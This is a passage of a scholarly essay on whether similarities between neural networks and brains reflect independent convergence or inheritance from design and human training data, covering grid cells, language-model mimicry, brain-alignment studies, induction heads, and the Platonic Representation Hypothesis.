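Schaeffer and colleagues also ask whether anyone would have predicted the feature from the model without already knowing about it. They think it highly improbable that networks trained on path integration would have led anyone to predict grid cells. Earlier work supports them. Before 2018, Ingmar Kanitscheider and Fiete had trained networks that solved hard navigation problems without grid-like units. An older hand-designed model came closer to predicting grid cells. Before the cells were discovered,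 its designers had proposed that the brain encodes space periodically, which implied cells that fire on a lattice, although a square one.

Nobody can now make that prediction about rats on a flat floor without already knowing the answer, even with the newer theories. But researchers can still test a theory on situations it was not built to fit. Theories based on path integration almost always imply that the firing fields of grid cells should form regular, densely packed lattices in three dimensions too. Recordings from animals moving in three dimensions have found no such lattice. Grid cells may be specialised for flat surfaces, but the theories don't yet explain why.

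## Can a language model trained on human writing converge on anything independently?

The lattice in the grid-cell networks came from the output that modellers trained them to produce. Language models are trained to produce human writing. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the network processes a huge amount of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next *token*, a word or part of a word. Because human minds produced the text, a trait the model shares with them may have come from the data, without any designer putting it there. The resemblance would then be inherited, and it isn't obvious that a language model can have any other kind.

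### Copying as an explanation

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) explain when copying makes a resemblance poor evidence of a deeper similarity. They discuss robot consciousness, but the reasoning applies to any hidden trait. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and birds avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern because it makes birds avoid them too. A monarch's wing pattern is good evidence that it is toxic, but a viceroy's is not, because the birds' reaction explains the pattern whether or not the viceroy is toxic.

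Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that pretraining makes language models mimics in this sense. A person who writes that Sacramento is the capital of California normally knows that it is. ChatGPT writes the same thing because it appears in human texts. If another city had appeared in those texts as the capital, ChatGPT would have named that city, even if Sacramento were still the capital. Schwitzgebel and Pober contrast this with a child who learns the word "blicket" while looking at a blicket. The child copies a sound, but says it because she knows what the object is.

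Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call a closely related difficulty the *gaming problem*. They explain in YFile (2023) that a system without feelings can use human-generated training data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people it has them. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. In an interview, Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), Birch accepts the inference from behaviour to feeling in animals whose nervous systems resemble ours and evolved as ours did, where common ancestry can support it. He sees a huge problem with the same inference for a system trained on trillions of words to mimic us. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* says a model may show signs of feeling either because it feels or because it has learned how to persuade us.

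The likelihood ratio shows how much this matters for functional similarity. Keep the earlier figures of 0.6 and 0.05, which gave a ratio of 12, and suppose there is also a 90% chance that copying would give a language model some human turn of phrase, whatever happened inside it. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.96}{0.905} \approx 1.06$$

The phrase is then almost no evidence about the mechanism that produced it.

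This doesn't show that a mimic lacks the hidden trait. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that the easiest way for a butterfly to produce the right colours might be to make a toxic chemical, and that a language model might succeed at mimicry by acquiring internal states like ours. But anyone who claims this needs either direct evidence of the trait or a reason to think the behaviour requires it. They also accept that a model becomes less of a pure mimic if later training rewards correct answers or success at a goal.

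### What writing leaves out

Human writing contains very little information about how the brain produced it. If a network trained on that writing turns out to use the same mechanism as a brain, copying the text may not be enough to explain why. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) leaves open the possibility that researchers might find the mechanisms behind an AI system's mimicry to be functionally equivalent to the neural mechanisms behind human behaviour.

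Schwitzgebel and Pober give a reason to expect convergence in some cases. The obvious way for a system to behave reliably, over a long time, as if it had long-term memory is to have long-term memory. This is close to the contravariance principle, with mimicry as the hard task. However, the task only requires the system to store information and retrieve it, which it could do in many ways, most of them unlike anything in a brain.

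Suppose a language model adds 47 and 38, and researchers then look inside it. They find one group of units that works out the last digit and another that estimates the rough size of the total. The findings about this model fall into two lists:

| Copying text would explain | Copying text would not explain |
|---|---|
| It answers 85, as many web pages do | Separate groups of units handle the last digit and the rough size |
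| It writes that it added 7 and 8, put down 5 and carried 1 | Changing the activity of the first group alters only the last digit |
| It sometimes forgets the carry and answers 75 | The same two groups are active when the numbers are spelled out in words |

Textbooks contain the sum, the method and the common mistake, but people don't write down which of their neurons handle the last digit. If brain recordings showed the same division of labour in people, it would be a candidate for discovered convergence. With a 10% chance that the training text would lead to this arrangement anyway, the likelihood ratio would be (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6)/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 4.4.

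Even the mechanisms in the right-hand list may be partly inherited. Handling the last digit separately is useful because people write numbers in base ten, a notation that both the brain and the network learned from other people. A network can therefore inherit from text the conditions that make a mechanism useful and still develop the mechanism independently.

The same sorting is useful when researchers give psychological names to patterns of activity inside a model. Suppose they find a pattern that appears when the model reads about danger and call it "fear". The name is borrowed, and the link with danger is probably inherited, since writers describe people being afraid in dangerous situations. If strengthening the pattern makes the model's advice more cautious, they have shown that the pattern affects behaviour. But writers also describe frightened people being cautious, so this effect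 may be inherited too. A better candidate for convergence would be something writers don't describe, such as the pattern interacting with the model's memory as fear does in an animal's brain.

A similarity between people and models that no text mentions can still have an ordinary explanation. De Varda and colleagues found that, across seven tasks, the number of tokens a reasoning model writes before answering predicts how long people spend on the same problems. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that this correlation doesn't establish a shared cause. Multiplying large numbers takes more steps than multiplying small ones by almost any method, so a person could take longer and a model could write more tokens without the two working in the same way.

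### Better models and closer matches

In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the largest claim of convergence for language models. They compared 36 language models and 594 vision models with brain scans of four people looking at thousands of photographs. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received one human-written caption for each. Like Storrs and colleagues, they checked whether photographs that produced similar activity in a brain region also produced similar activity in the model, but they did no fitting. Each model's score was an average over the nine best-matching brain regions out of 180.

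Models that did better on standard tests matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Shen and colleagues also followed a family of smaller language models, Pythia, through training. The match with the brain began to rise within the first 1% of training and levelled off at about 10%, when scores on two language tests were only about half their maximum. The researchers conclude that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards greater ability, and they compare the result to the separate evolution of camera eyes in vertebrates and octopuses.

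Comparing the language models to octopus and vertebrate eyes overstates the models' independence. The models learned from human writing, which gave them a common source with the brains in the scanner, while octopuses and vertebrates had no such link. The captions used in the test added a second common source, because the people who wrote them had already picked out what a person would notice in each photograph. A model that understands captions better will recover more of what people see, even if it does so by quite different means. Many of the 36 models also belong to a few families, such as Qwen and Llama, and some are retrained versions of others in the set, so they don't count as 36 separate attempts.

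Shen and colleagues suggest that the correlation is higher for language because language puts tighter constraints on a system. Inheritance would also produce this difference, since text is a more direct product of human minds than photographs are. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The timing doesn't show that the brain match was necessary. A model can learn which words have related meanings long before it can answer questions, so any measure sensitive to word meaning will rise early. In the middle layers, the match even declined moderately after the first 10% of training, while the models kept improving.

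*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tests more directly whether language models need the information that predicts brain activity. It trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to model the same text. These models then did worse on tests of linguistic competence, especially those of meaning and grammar. Unless the extra training did separate damage, this is evidence that the information plays a causal role in the model's performance, which a correlation can't provide. It is little evidence that models developed this trait independently, because a trait that came from human writing can be just as useful as one that didn't.

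### How much of the match is language?

Most comparisons of language models with brains use a fitted linear mapping. In the most influential one, from 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on three sets of recordings from people reading or listening. The best was GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights. In one set of recordings, it accounted for all the variation that any model could explain. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, which Schrimpf's team took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Untrained transformers also did surprisingly well.

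Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. In one set, people had read passages of three or four sentences. The 2021 study had fitted the mapping on some sentences and tested it on others, often from the same passage. Brain signals drift slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings for reasons that may have nothing to do with their content. Hadidi and colleagues built a comparison model that contained no words, only information about which sentences were close together in the same passage. It predicted the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL, or better.

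They then held out whole passages for the test. The wordless model's score fell to zero, as its design guaranteed, and GPT2-XL's score fell too. Among models that use a word's context, better next-word prediction no longer correlated with a better match to the brain.

The remaining match might still reflect something simple. To find out, the team calculated how much of it a simpler set of features could account for:

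$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{language model}}}$$

Each $R^2$ is the share of variation in the recordings that a model explains. If a language model explains 4%, the simple features explain 3%, and the two together explain 3.8%, then $\Omega$ is 1 − 0.8/4, or 80%. The language model adds little to what the simple features already explain.

An earlier analysis by the same team, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, added features one at a time for the two experiments in which people read passages:

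| Features in the simpler model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its place in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also a fixed meaning for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also the sense of the word in this sentence | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also the structure of the sentence | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The 2026 study found similar results on all three sets of recordings. Position, word counts and, for the passages, fixed word meanings accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained.

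Sentence length and word position weaken the case for convergence because they are features of the experiment, and a network can encode them without having learned any language. Feghhi and colleagues explain that an untrained network's first nonlinear step tends to turn random numbers into slightly positive ones, so the summed activity over a sentence grows with the number of words. In the 2026 study, position and word counts accounted for over 98% of what the untrained GPT2-XL predicted. This removes most of the evidence, at least in these recordings, that the transformer design is brain-like before training.

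Word meanings are part of language, but the models probably inherited them from human writing. One of the simple models, GloVe, gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. If "doctor" and "nurse" are close together in GloVe and also produce similar activity in a reader's brain, the people who wrote the text are an obvious common source.

We shouldn't apply these results to every study, though. *Open reviews* (2025), a public review of an earlier version of the paper, agrees with the correction but points out that most work in the field had already kept neighbouring recordings together when dividing up the data. It cites two studies that still found a link between next-word prediction and brain match, one with about 100 people in each of two kinds of recording and the other with five hours of stories per person. Hadidi and colleagues limit their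 conclusions to the three datasets they analysed. They add that position may not be just a nuisance, because in one dataset the brain's activity built up over each sentence as the reader put its meaning together.

More recently, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that transformers predicted activity across much of the brain in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The match varied between layers, but neither how surprising each word was nor how much each layer compressed its information reproduced this variation. Both should have done so if the brain and the model matched because they predict words or compress information in the same way. The paper instead proposes that they share stable relations between word meanings, which the model could easily have learned from text.

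### Induction heads and remembered lists

A stronger case for convergence would compare particular mechanisms. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) does this for *induction heads*. Each layer of a transformer runs many attention operations in parallel, called heads. An induction head helps the model continue a sequence it has seen before. If the input was "light cat table water" and "cat" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "table".

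An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, and the pair can work in two known ways. In one, the earlier head adds the identity of the previous token to each token's record, so the record for "table" includes the information that "cat" came just before it. When "cat" returns, the induction head finds that record and copies "table" to the output. In the other, the earlier head acts when "cat" returns, finding its first occurrence and passing on that position, which is 2. The induction head then copies "table" from position 3.

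The human side of the comparison comes from experiments in which people study a list of words and recall them in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another from nearby in the list, and more often a later word than an earlier one. An influential psychological theory, the *contextual maintenance and retrieval* model (CMR), explains this with a mental context that changes a little with each word:

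$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the context after word $i$, $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is what the word adds to it, $\beta$ sets the size of that addition, and $\rho$ shrinks the old context. If $\beta$ is 0.7 and the words are unrelated, $\rho$ is about 0.71. After "light cat table", the context contains "table" at a strength of 0.7, "cat" at 0.5 and "light" at 0.36. Words studied close together therefore have similar contexts. Recalling "cat" brings back its context, which cues the words studied near it. This cue is stronger for later words because "cat" was part of the context when "table" arrived, but not when "light" did.

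Ji-An and colleagues show mathematically that CMR resembles the kind of induction head that looks up a position. In CMR, a word retrieves its old context, which then retrieves another word. The transformer follows similar steps, with tokens in place of words and positions in place of contexts. One difference is that CMR updates its context step by step, whereas a transformer can label all the positions at once.

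They then tested trained models by giving them a sequence of random tokens that repeated once. For each head, they measured how attention varied with distance from the earlier occurrence of the current token and adjusted CMR's four settings to fit the resulting curve. Across 12 models, the average squared error for the 20 strongest induction heads was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with as many adjustable settings. The fitted values of $\beta$ were also in a similar range to those for people.

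Removing the 10% of attention heads that best fitted CMR usually did more harm to a model's ability to use earlier text than removing the same number at random. Ji-An and colleagues caution that some other property of those heads may have caused the harm, and that the remaining heads can compensate for the removed ones.

Nobody designed transformers to imitate CMR, although their designers did supply attention and a way to represent position. Because the test used random tokens, the heads couldn't have relied on familiar phrases or related meanings learned from human writing. But their preference for later tokens probably comes from the training objective, since a head that helps predict the next token has to look at what followed the current token when it last appeared. People who can recall a list in any order don't have to predict the next word, so their preference for later words may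 have a different cause.

The attention that spills over to other neighbours is more interesting because it would not help a head that only copied the next token. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that it helps when memory is unreliable, because a nearby word can restart the sequence if the next one is lost. In that case, people and networks might have converged on a solution to the same problem. However, writers often repeat a phrase with a word added or left out, so attending to nearby tokens would also help a network trained on such text. Human memory may itself have shaped those repetitions, in which case the network would have inherited the pattern from people indirectly.

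The fit also doesn't show the mechanism. Both kinds of induction head attend to the same token, but only the one that looks up a position works like CMR. Ji-An and colleagues say they don't know whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers. CMR is a theory based largely on what people recall, so a head that matches it resembles human memory only as far as the theory is right.

### Changing what the network reads

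The most direct way to detect inheritance is to change the training data and see which similarities remain. The vision researchers trained the same network separately on ordinary photographs, satellite images and images of cells, and some of the match with the brain remained in all three cases. For induction heads, researchers could train a transformer on computer-generated sequences and control the proportions of exact and altered repeats. If attention spread to neighbouring tokens at all proportions, as it does in models of human text, human writing would not be needed to explain the spread. If the spread changed with the proportions, the data would be the better explanation.

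An artificial language would keep more of the original task, since the network would still have to learn a grammar and keep track of meanings. But the inventor's choices could build in a likeness, as the place-cell targets did for grid cells, so researchers would need to try many languages, including some with rules that no human language follows.

Removing some human text from the training data is a good way to test whether a model can independently develop traits that people describe. If a model trained without any passages about fear still developed the pattern that researchers had named "fear", it couldn't have learned the pattern from explicit descriptions. The filter would have to be very thorough, because fear also affects what characters do in stories that never mention it. Filtering is of little use for traits such as the effects of memory on word order, which may be present in every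 paragraph people write.

Some evidence suggests that the content of the training data affects how well a language model matches the brain. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the parts of stories where a language model predicted brain responses poorly mostly involved social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Further training of GPT-2 XL on data about these subjects improved the match. We would expect this if the similarity is inherited from the training data, but the new data may also have given the model practice at a task that human brains perform.

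A control with non-human data can leave the same ambiguity. Suppose the match with the brain is specific to human language, as the title of *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) states. A network trained on anything else lacks both the common source and the task of understanding human language, so either could explain its failure to match the brain. A match that persists after the change of data is therefore more informative than one that disappears.

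Researchers could also remove human writing but keep the pressure to communicate, by training networks that have to invent their own signals to complete a shared task. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say that their argument does not apply to AI that isn't built on mimicry, which would include these networks. If the networks developed a mechanism that human brains use for language, copying human text could not explain it, though their designers' choices might.

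## What does a real convergence leave unsettled?

Even if researchers rule out both design and human data as the reason a network and a brain share a feature, they still don't know what made the two converge. They therefore can't say which other systems should have the same feature. They also don't know whether the feature does the same job in both, or how much weight to give the differences between the two systems.

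### One best description of the world, or overlapping constraints?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable networks with different objectives and different kinds of training data are growing alike because they are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same events, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same underlying structure.

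They support this with a simplified mathematical argument. Suppose a network learns to represent two observations as similar if they tend to occur close together. Apart from a constant, the similarity it learns is

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of finding $a$ and $b$ together. If lemons and yellow things appear together four times as often as chance would predict, $K$ is log 4, or about 1.4. If every event leaves one distinct trace in pictures and one in text, these frequencies are the same in both, so the two networks learn the same similarities.

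Real pictures and sentences don't meet that condition, because a sentence can't fully convey a total eclipse and a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues therefore expect two systems to agree only as far as their inputs share information. Within that limit, they expect agreement to grow because systems that must do many tasks have fewer solutions available (the contravariance principle again), larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions.

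The rival account, set out in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* by Victoria Bosch and colleagues, is that systems align where their constraints overlap. Umwelt is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and act on. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet light but not red. A system's constraints include its senses, body, goals and energy supply, and for a network they include its architecture, training data and objective. There may be no single best representation, because a representation that suits one set of constraints may be wasteful under another.

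The two accounts diverge most clearly in how they explain differences between capable systems. On the Platonic account, differences that don't come from missing information should be errors that shrink as systems improve. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied. On the Umwelt account, many differences should be systematic and useful, and should persist even in very capable systems.

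Bosch and colleagues cite differences of this kind between species and between people: mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor while humans have three, and people who learn to read develop a brain region for written words. But a shrimp and a human receive different information, so the Platonic account allows for that difference too. A stronger objection is that researchers have compared a narrow range of systems. People took the photographs, chose the categories and based common architectures partly on human vision, so the models may agree because they all share a human setting. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need to compare capable systems that receive the same rich information but have very different goals.

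There is little evidence of that kind so far. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among networks that learn to predict an environment, with limits that depend on their architecture. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if the Platonic account is right, larger models and models trained on more tasks should match brain recordings better. The vision networks that Gokce and Schrimpf trained fit this prediction only at first, since their match with neurons levelled off as training increased.

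### What the similarity scores show

Much of the argument concerns an experiment in which Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the items with the most similar internal activity, and counted how many appeared on both lists. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, while unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is a strong match.

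They had also used measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such scores rise with a model's size even when two models have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more accidental similarity, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The correction is to shuffle the captions, find the score $c$ that chance rarely exceeds, and rescale the real score $s$:

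$$s_{\text{cal}} = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

If a small model scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a chance level of 0.52, both score about 0.17 after correcting for chance, and the large model's apparent advantage disappears. In the real data, the correction reduced the correlation between language ability and CKA, a whole-pattern measure, from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall arrangement.

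Even when models agree about which items are nearest neighbours, the agreement may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much higher scores. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between vision and language held steady as the collection grew.

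Koepke and colleagues also tested whether short captions caused the gap by giving the language models descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement with the vision models improved, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, agreement remained at 51–58% of the level between vision models. This favours the Umwelt account, since if missing information had caused the gap, adding more should have kept closing it. The result isn't decisive, however, because even a long description omits much of what a picture shows.

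In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important contrast is between relations and distances. For each model, they drew the shortest network of links connecting all the items, and they found that better models shared more of these links. When they also required the lengths of the links to agree, the scores fell and the advantage of better models faded. The fading advantage is more informative than the fall in scores, which was inevitable because the requirement was severe. At a middle setting, a link whose length differed by 5% between two models counted for less than a hundredth of a perfect match.

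These conclusions conflict less than they appear to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the studies used tests of different strictness, so the same pair of models could pass one and fail another. In the test by You and colleagues, about 88% of the links that models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so that test mostly repeated the neighbour count. The collapse in large collections is at least partly due to a change of scale, since the ten nearest items out of millions are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024.

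Shi and colleagues also question the correction for chance. When researchers take the best score over all pairs of layers, the chance level can vary between models in a way that makes the correction remove a real trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the score's correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. At a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its direction after correction. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge on an overall arrangement.

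Agreement about near neighbours and broad categories is compatible with both accounts, but the scores don't yet explain, under either account, why a particular network resembles a particular brain. Explaining that requires changing one constraint at a time, as in the studies that varied training images.

### Does a successful match allow an inference to mechanism?

Knowing why two systems converged would not establish that the shared feature does the same job in both. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers often get the logic of this step backwards. If a model works as the brain does, its activity should correlate with brain recordings. But inferring from such a correlation that the model works as the brain does is the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*.

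Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one containing clockwork and the other a microchip. We can read the time from either clock, but opening one would not show us how the other works. Guest and Martin also accuse researchers of applying their rule selectively. Researchers take a network's match with the brain as support for a shared mechanism, but when the network mistakes a slightly altered picture of a panda for a gibbon, they usually decide to change its training or design rather than conclude that it works differently from a brain.

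The usual reply is that scientists are making a probabilistic inference, not a deduction. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* gives the example of Socrates, who is always in a foul mood after rising early. If he is usually cheerful on other days, a foul mood makes it more likely that he rose early, though it doesn't prove it, because other things can spoil his mood. Guest and Martin accept that inference can be probabilistic, and say they don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. But they insist that probabilistic arguments also need true premises about how models relate to brains.

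Their objection is strongest when a system with a different mechanism would have matched just as well. Both clocks would show the right time whichever mechanism they contained, so the match between their faces has a likelihood ratio of 1. If both clocks instead ran slow by the same amount in warm weather, that match would be some evidence that both have pendulums, because a metal pendulum lengthens and swings more slowly when it is warm, while a quartz crystal is much less affected.

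The two clocks even share a mechanism if it is described coarsely, since both count oscillations, whether of a pendulum or wheel in clockwork or of a crystal in a quartz clock. Their mechanisms differ if the description includes the gears.

### The same output from different hidden activity

In linear networks, which have no nonlinear step, we can see exactly how a match can mislead. Braun and colleagues, who hid the elephants in a digit-recognition network, worked out every way such a network with one hidden layer can solve a task perfectly.

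Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, whose task is to reproduce its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. Three versions do this perfectly:

| | Hidden activity | Output weights | Sum of all squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 4 |
| Network B | $4x_1$ and $x_2$ | ¼ and 1 | 18.06 |
| Network C | $x_1$ and $4x_2$ | 1 and ¼ | 18.06 |

Each network now receives the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). In A, the pattern of hidden activity for (1, 1) is equally far from the other two patterns. In B, the three patterns are (4, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 1), so the pattern for (1, 1) is close to the one for (1, 0) and far from the one for (0, 1). In C, it is close to the one for (0, 1) and far from the one for (1, 0). Comparing nearest neighbours would suggest that B and C treat these inputs in opposite ways, though their outputs never differ. Comparing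 them with a fitted linear mapping would show them as identical.

The same trick works for any change to the hidden layer that the output weights can undo. If $W_1$ holds the input weights and $W_2$ the output weights, the network's output is $W_2W_1x$, and for any invertible table of numbers $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1) = W_2W_1$$

Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden activity but compute different things. For example, both could use A's hidden layer, with one outputting $x_1 + x_2$ and the other $x_1 - x_2$.

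A penalty on the squared weights ties hidden activity much more closely to function. In the task of reproducing the inputs, the two weights on each route must multiply to 1, and $w^2 + 1/w^2$ is smallest when $w$ is 1 or −1. Network A therefore has a smaller penalty than B or C. The penalty also favors different hidden layers for addition and subtraction. The network with the smallest penalty for $x_1 + x_2$ keeps only the sum in its hidden layer, which lowers the penalty from 4 to about 2.8, and the one for $x_1 - x_2$ keeps only the difference.

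For a given function, the penalty fixes how far apart the hidden patterns are but not what each unit does. A network whose hidden units hold $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ also has a penalty of 4 and the same distances as A. The distances do not fully determine the function either, because a network that returns its inputs in swapped order can use A's hidden layer with the same penalty.

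In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that two facts about neurons determine what each unit does. Firing rates can't be negative, and firing uses energy. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. If each unit holds one input, adding 1 keeps its activity from going negative, and the pair's squared activities add up to about 2.7 on average. If the units hold the mixtures above, each needs 1.41 added instead, and the average total rises to about 4.7. Giving each unit its own input therefore uses less energy. This can change if the inputs are linked, because some extreme combinations may then never occur.

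A penalty on energy use can even affect which method a network uses. Whittington and Dorrell describe a task with four points, where two opposite corners of a square belong to one class and the other two to another. The classes also differ in a third coordinate. When this difference is large, the network that uses the least energy computes the class from the third coordinate with two hidden units. When it is small, the network that uses the least energy has one unit for each point. Both networks give the right answers, but recordings from single units would show which method a network was using.

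If brains and networks both limit the resources they use, similar hidden activity is better evidence that they compute the same thing. But they may limit different resources. Braun and colleagues show that when all of a network's weights are kept small, the similarities among its hidden activity patterns reflect both the inputs and the required outputs. When the hidden activity and output weights are kept small instead, those similarities reflect only the outputs, as far as the inputs allow. A brain and a network could therefore perform the same function and still look different on a similarity measure, because one keeps its connections weak and the other keeps its activity low.

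### How much should the differences count?

In ordinary photographs, a leopard's spots nearly always come with a leopard's shape, so a network that relied on the spots could predict the responses of neurons sensitive to the shape. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made this kind of objection in 2022 in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, where they argued that high scores on collections of brain and behavioural data don't identify the features responsible for the match. Researchers need experiments that change one feature at a time to identify those features. Psychologists have done such experiments for decades, and Bowers and colleagues concluded that the networks explained almost none of their results.

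The best-known example uses pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. In a 2019 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, when people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. A standard convolutional network chose it about 22% of the time. Bowers and colleagues also pointed to *uncrowding*. People find it harder to judge a small figure when a square surrounds it, but adding more squares in a row can make the judgement easy again. Standard convolutional networks don't show this recovery.

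Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network is a reason to build a better one. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and colleagues called for a common set of tests that any image-processing model could take. These are good reasons to continue the research, but they don't show that a particular network already sees as people do. A model's eventual success is also less surprising if researchers have revised it repeatedly.

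Some networks have since come close to people on the test of shape and texture. Geirhos and colleagues got their network to choose shape about 81% of the time by training it on pictures with scrambled textures. A Google vision transformer with 22 billion weights reached 87% in 2023. Zejin Lu and colleagues reported in 2025 that a network relied on shape more than any earlier model when its training pictures started out blurred and faded and gradually sharpened, as an infant's vision does. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* still describes most conventionally trained networks as biased towards texture.

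How a network came to prefer shape affects what we can infer from the match. Scrambling the textures makes texture useless for the task, so the designers have largely built in the preference for shape. The infant-like training is more informative because it copies the conditions of human development rather than the preference itself. But the blur in this training removes fine texture, so the designers' choice still favours a preference for shape.

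A remaining difference counts against a claim if it concerns the ability the claim is about. A network that names objects by their texture doesn't recognise objects the way people do, however well it predicts responses in IT. Its early filters could still detect edges the way cells in V1 do. Any system that has to use shape must find outlines, and a system that uses texture may need edges too.

### Changing the part and watching what happens

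Researchers can test a claim about causal roles by interfering with the matched parts. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo published a test in which they used an image-recognition network to control neurons in area V4 of macaques' brains. They fitted a linear mapping from a layer of the network to sites in V4, then used the network to adjust a picture's pixels step by step until the predicted response at a chosen site was as strong as possible. The resulting pictures looked like abstract textures.

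When the monkeys saw these pictures, activity at the chosen sites typically rose about 40% above the highest level that natural pictures had produced. The researchers could also often raise activity at one site while keeping it low at nearby ones. These results are much harder to explain as an accident than a good score on ordinary photographs, because the network had to predict what would drive the neurons well outside the range of pictures used to fit the mapping. Still, the model predicted only about 54% of the explainable variation in responses to the artificial pictures, compared with nearly 90% for natural ones.

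The experiment tested what drives the neurons but not how the rest of the brain uses their activity. Two parts could respond to the same pictures but have different effects on the systems they belong to. To test for this, researchers can disable the matched part in each system and compare which abilities suffer. If a group of units and a patch of cortex both serve face recognition, disabling either should make it harder to tell faces apart but barely affect recognizing chairs.

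Two parts can have different functions even if damaging them causes similar impairments. Disrupting grid cells in mice and removing grid-like units from a network both impaired path integration, but the units that track position in such networks may be band units instead. Removing a part can also disrupt other parts that depend on its usual level of activity.

A more exact test would change the part's activity to the value it would have in a different situation. Suppose researchers could set a mouse's grid cells to the pattern for a place 20 centimetres further north, without disturbing anything else. If the mouse uses these cells to track its position, it should miss its nest by 20 centimetres when it runs home in the dark. The same change to a network's grid units should move its estimate of position by 20 centimetres if it tracks position with those units, but hardly at all if it uses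 its band units instead.
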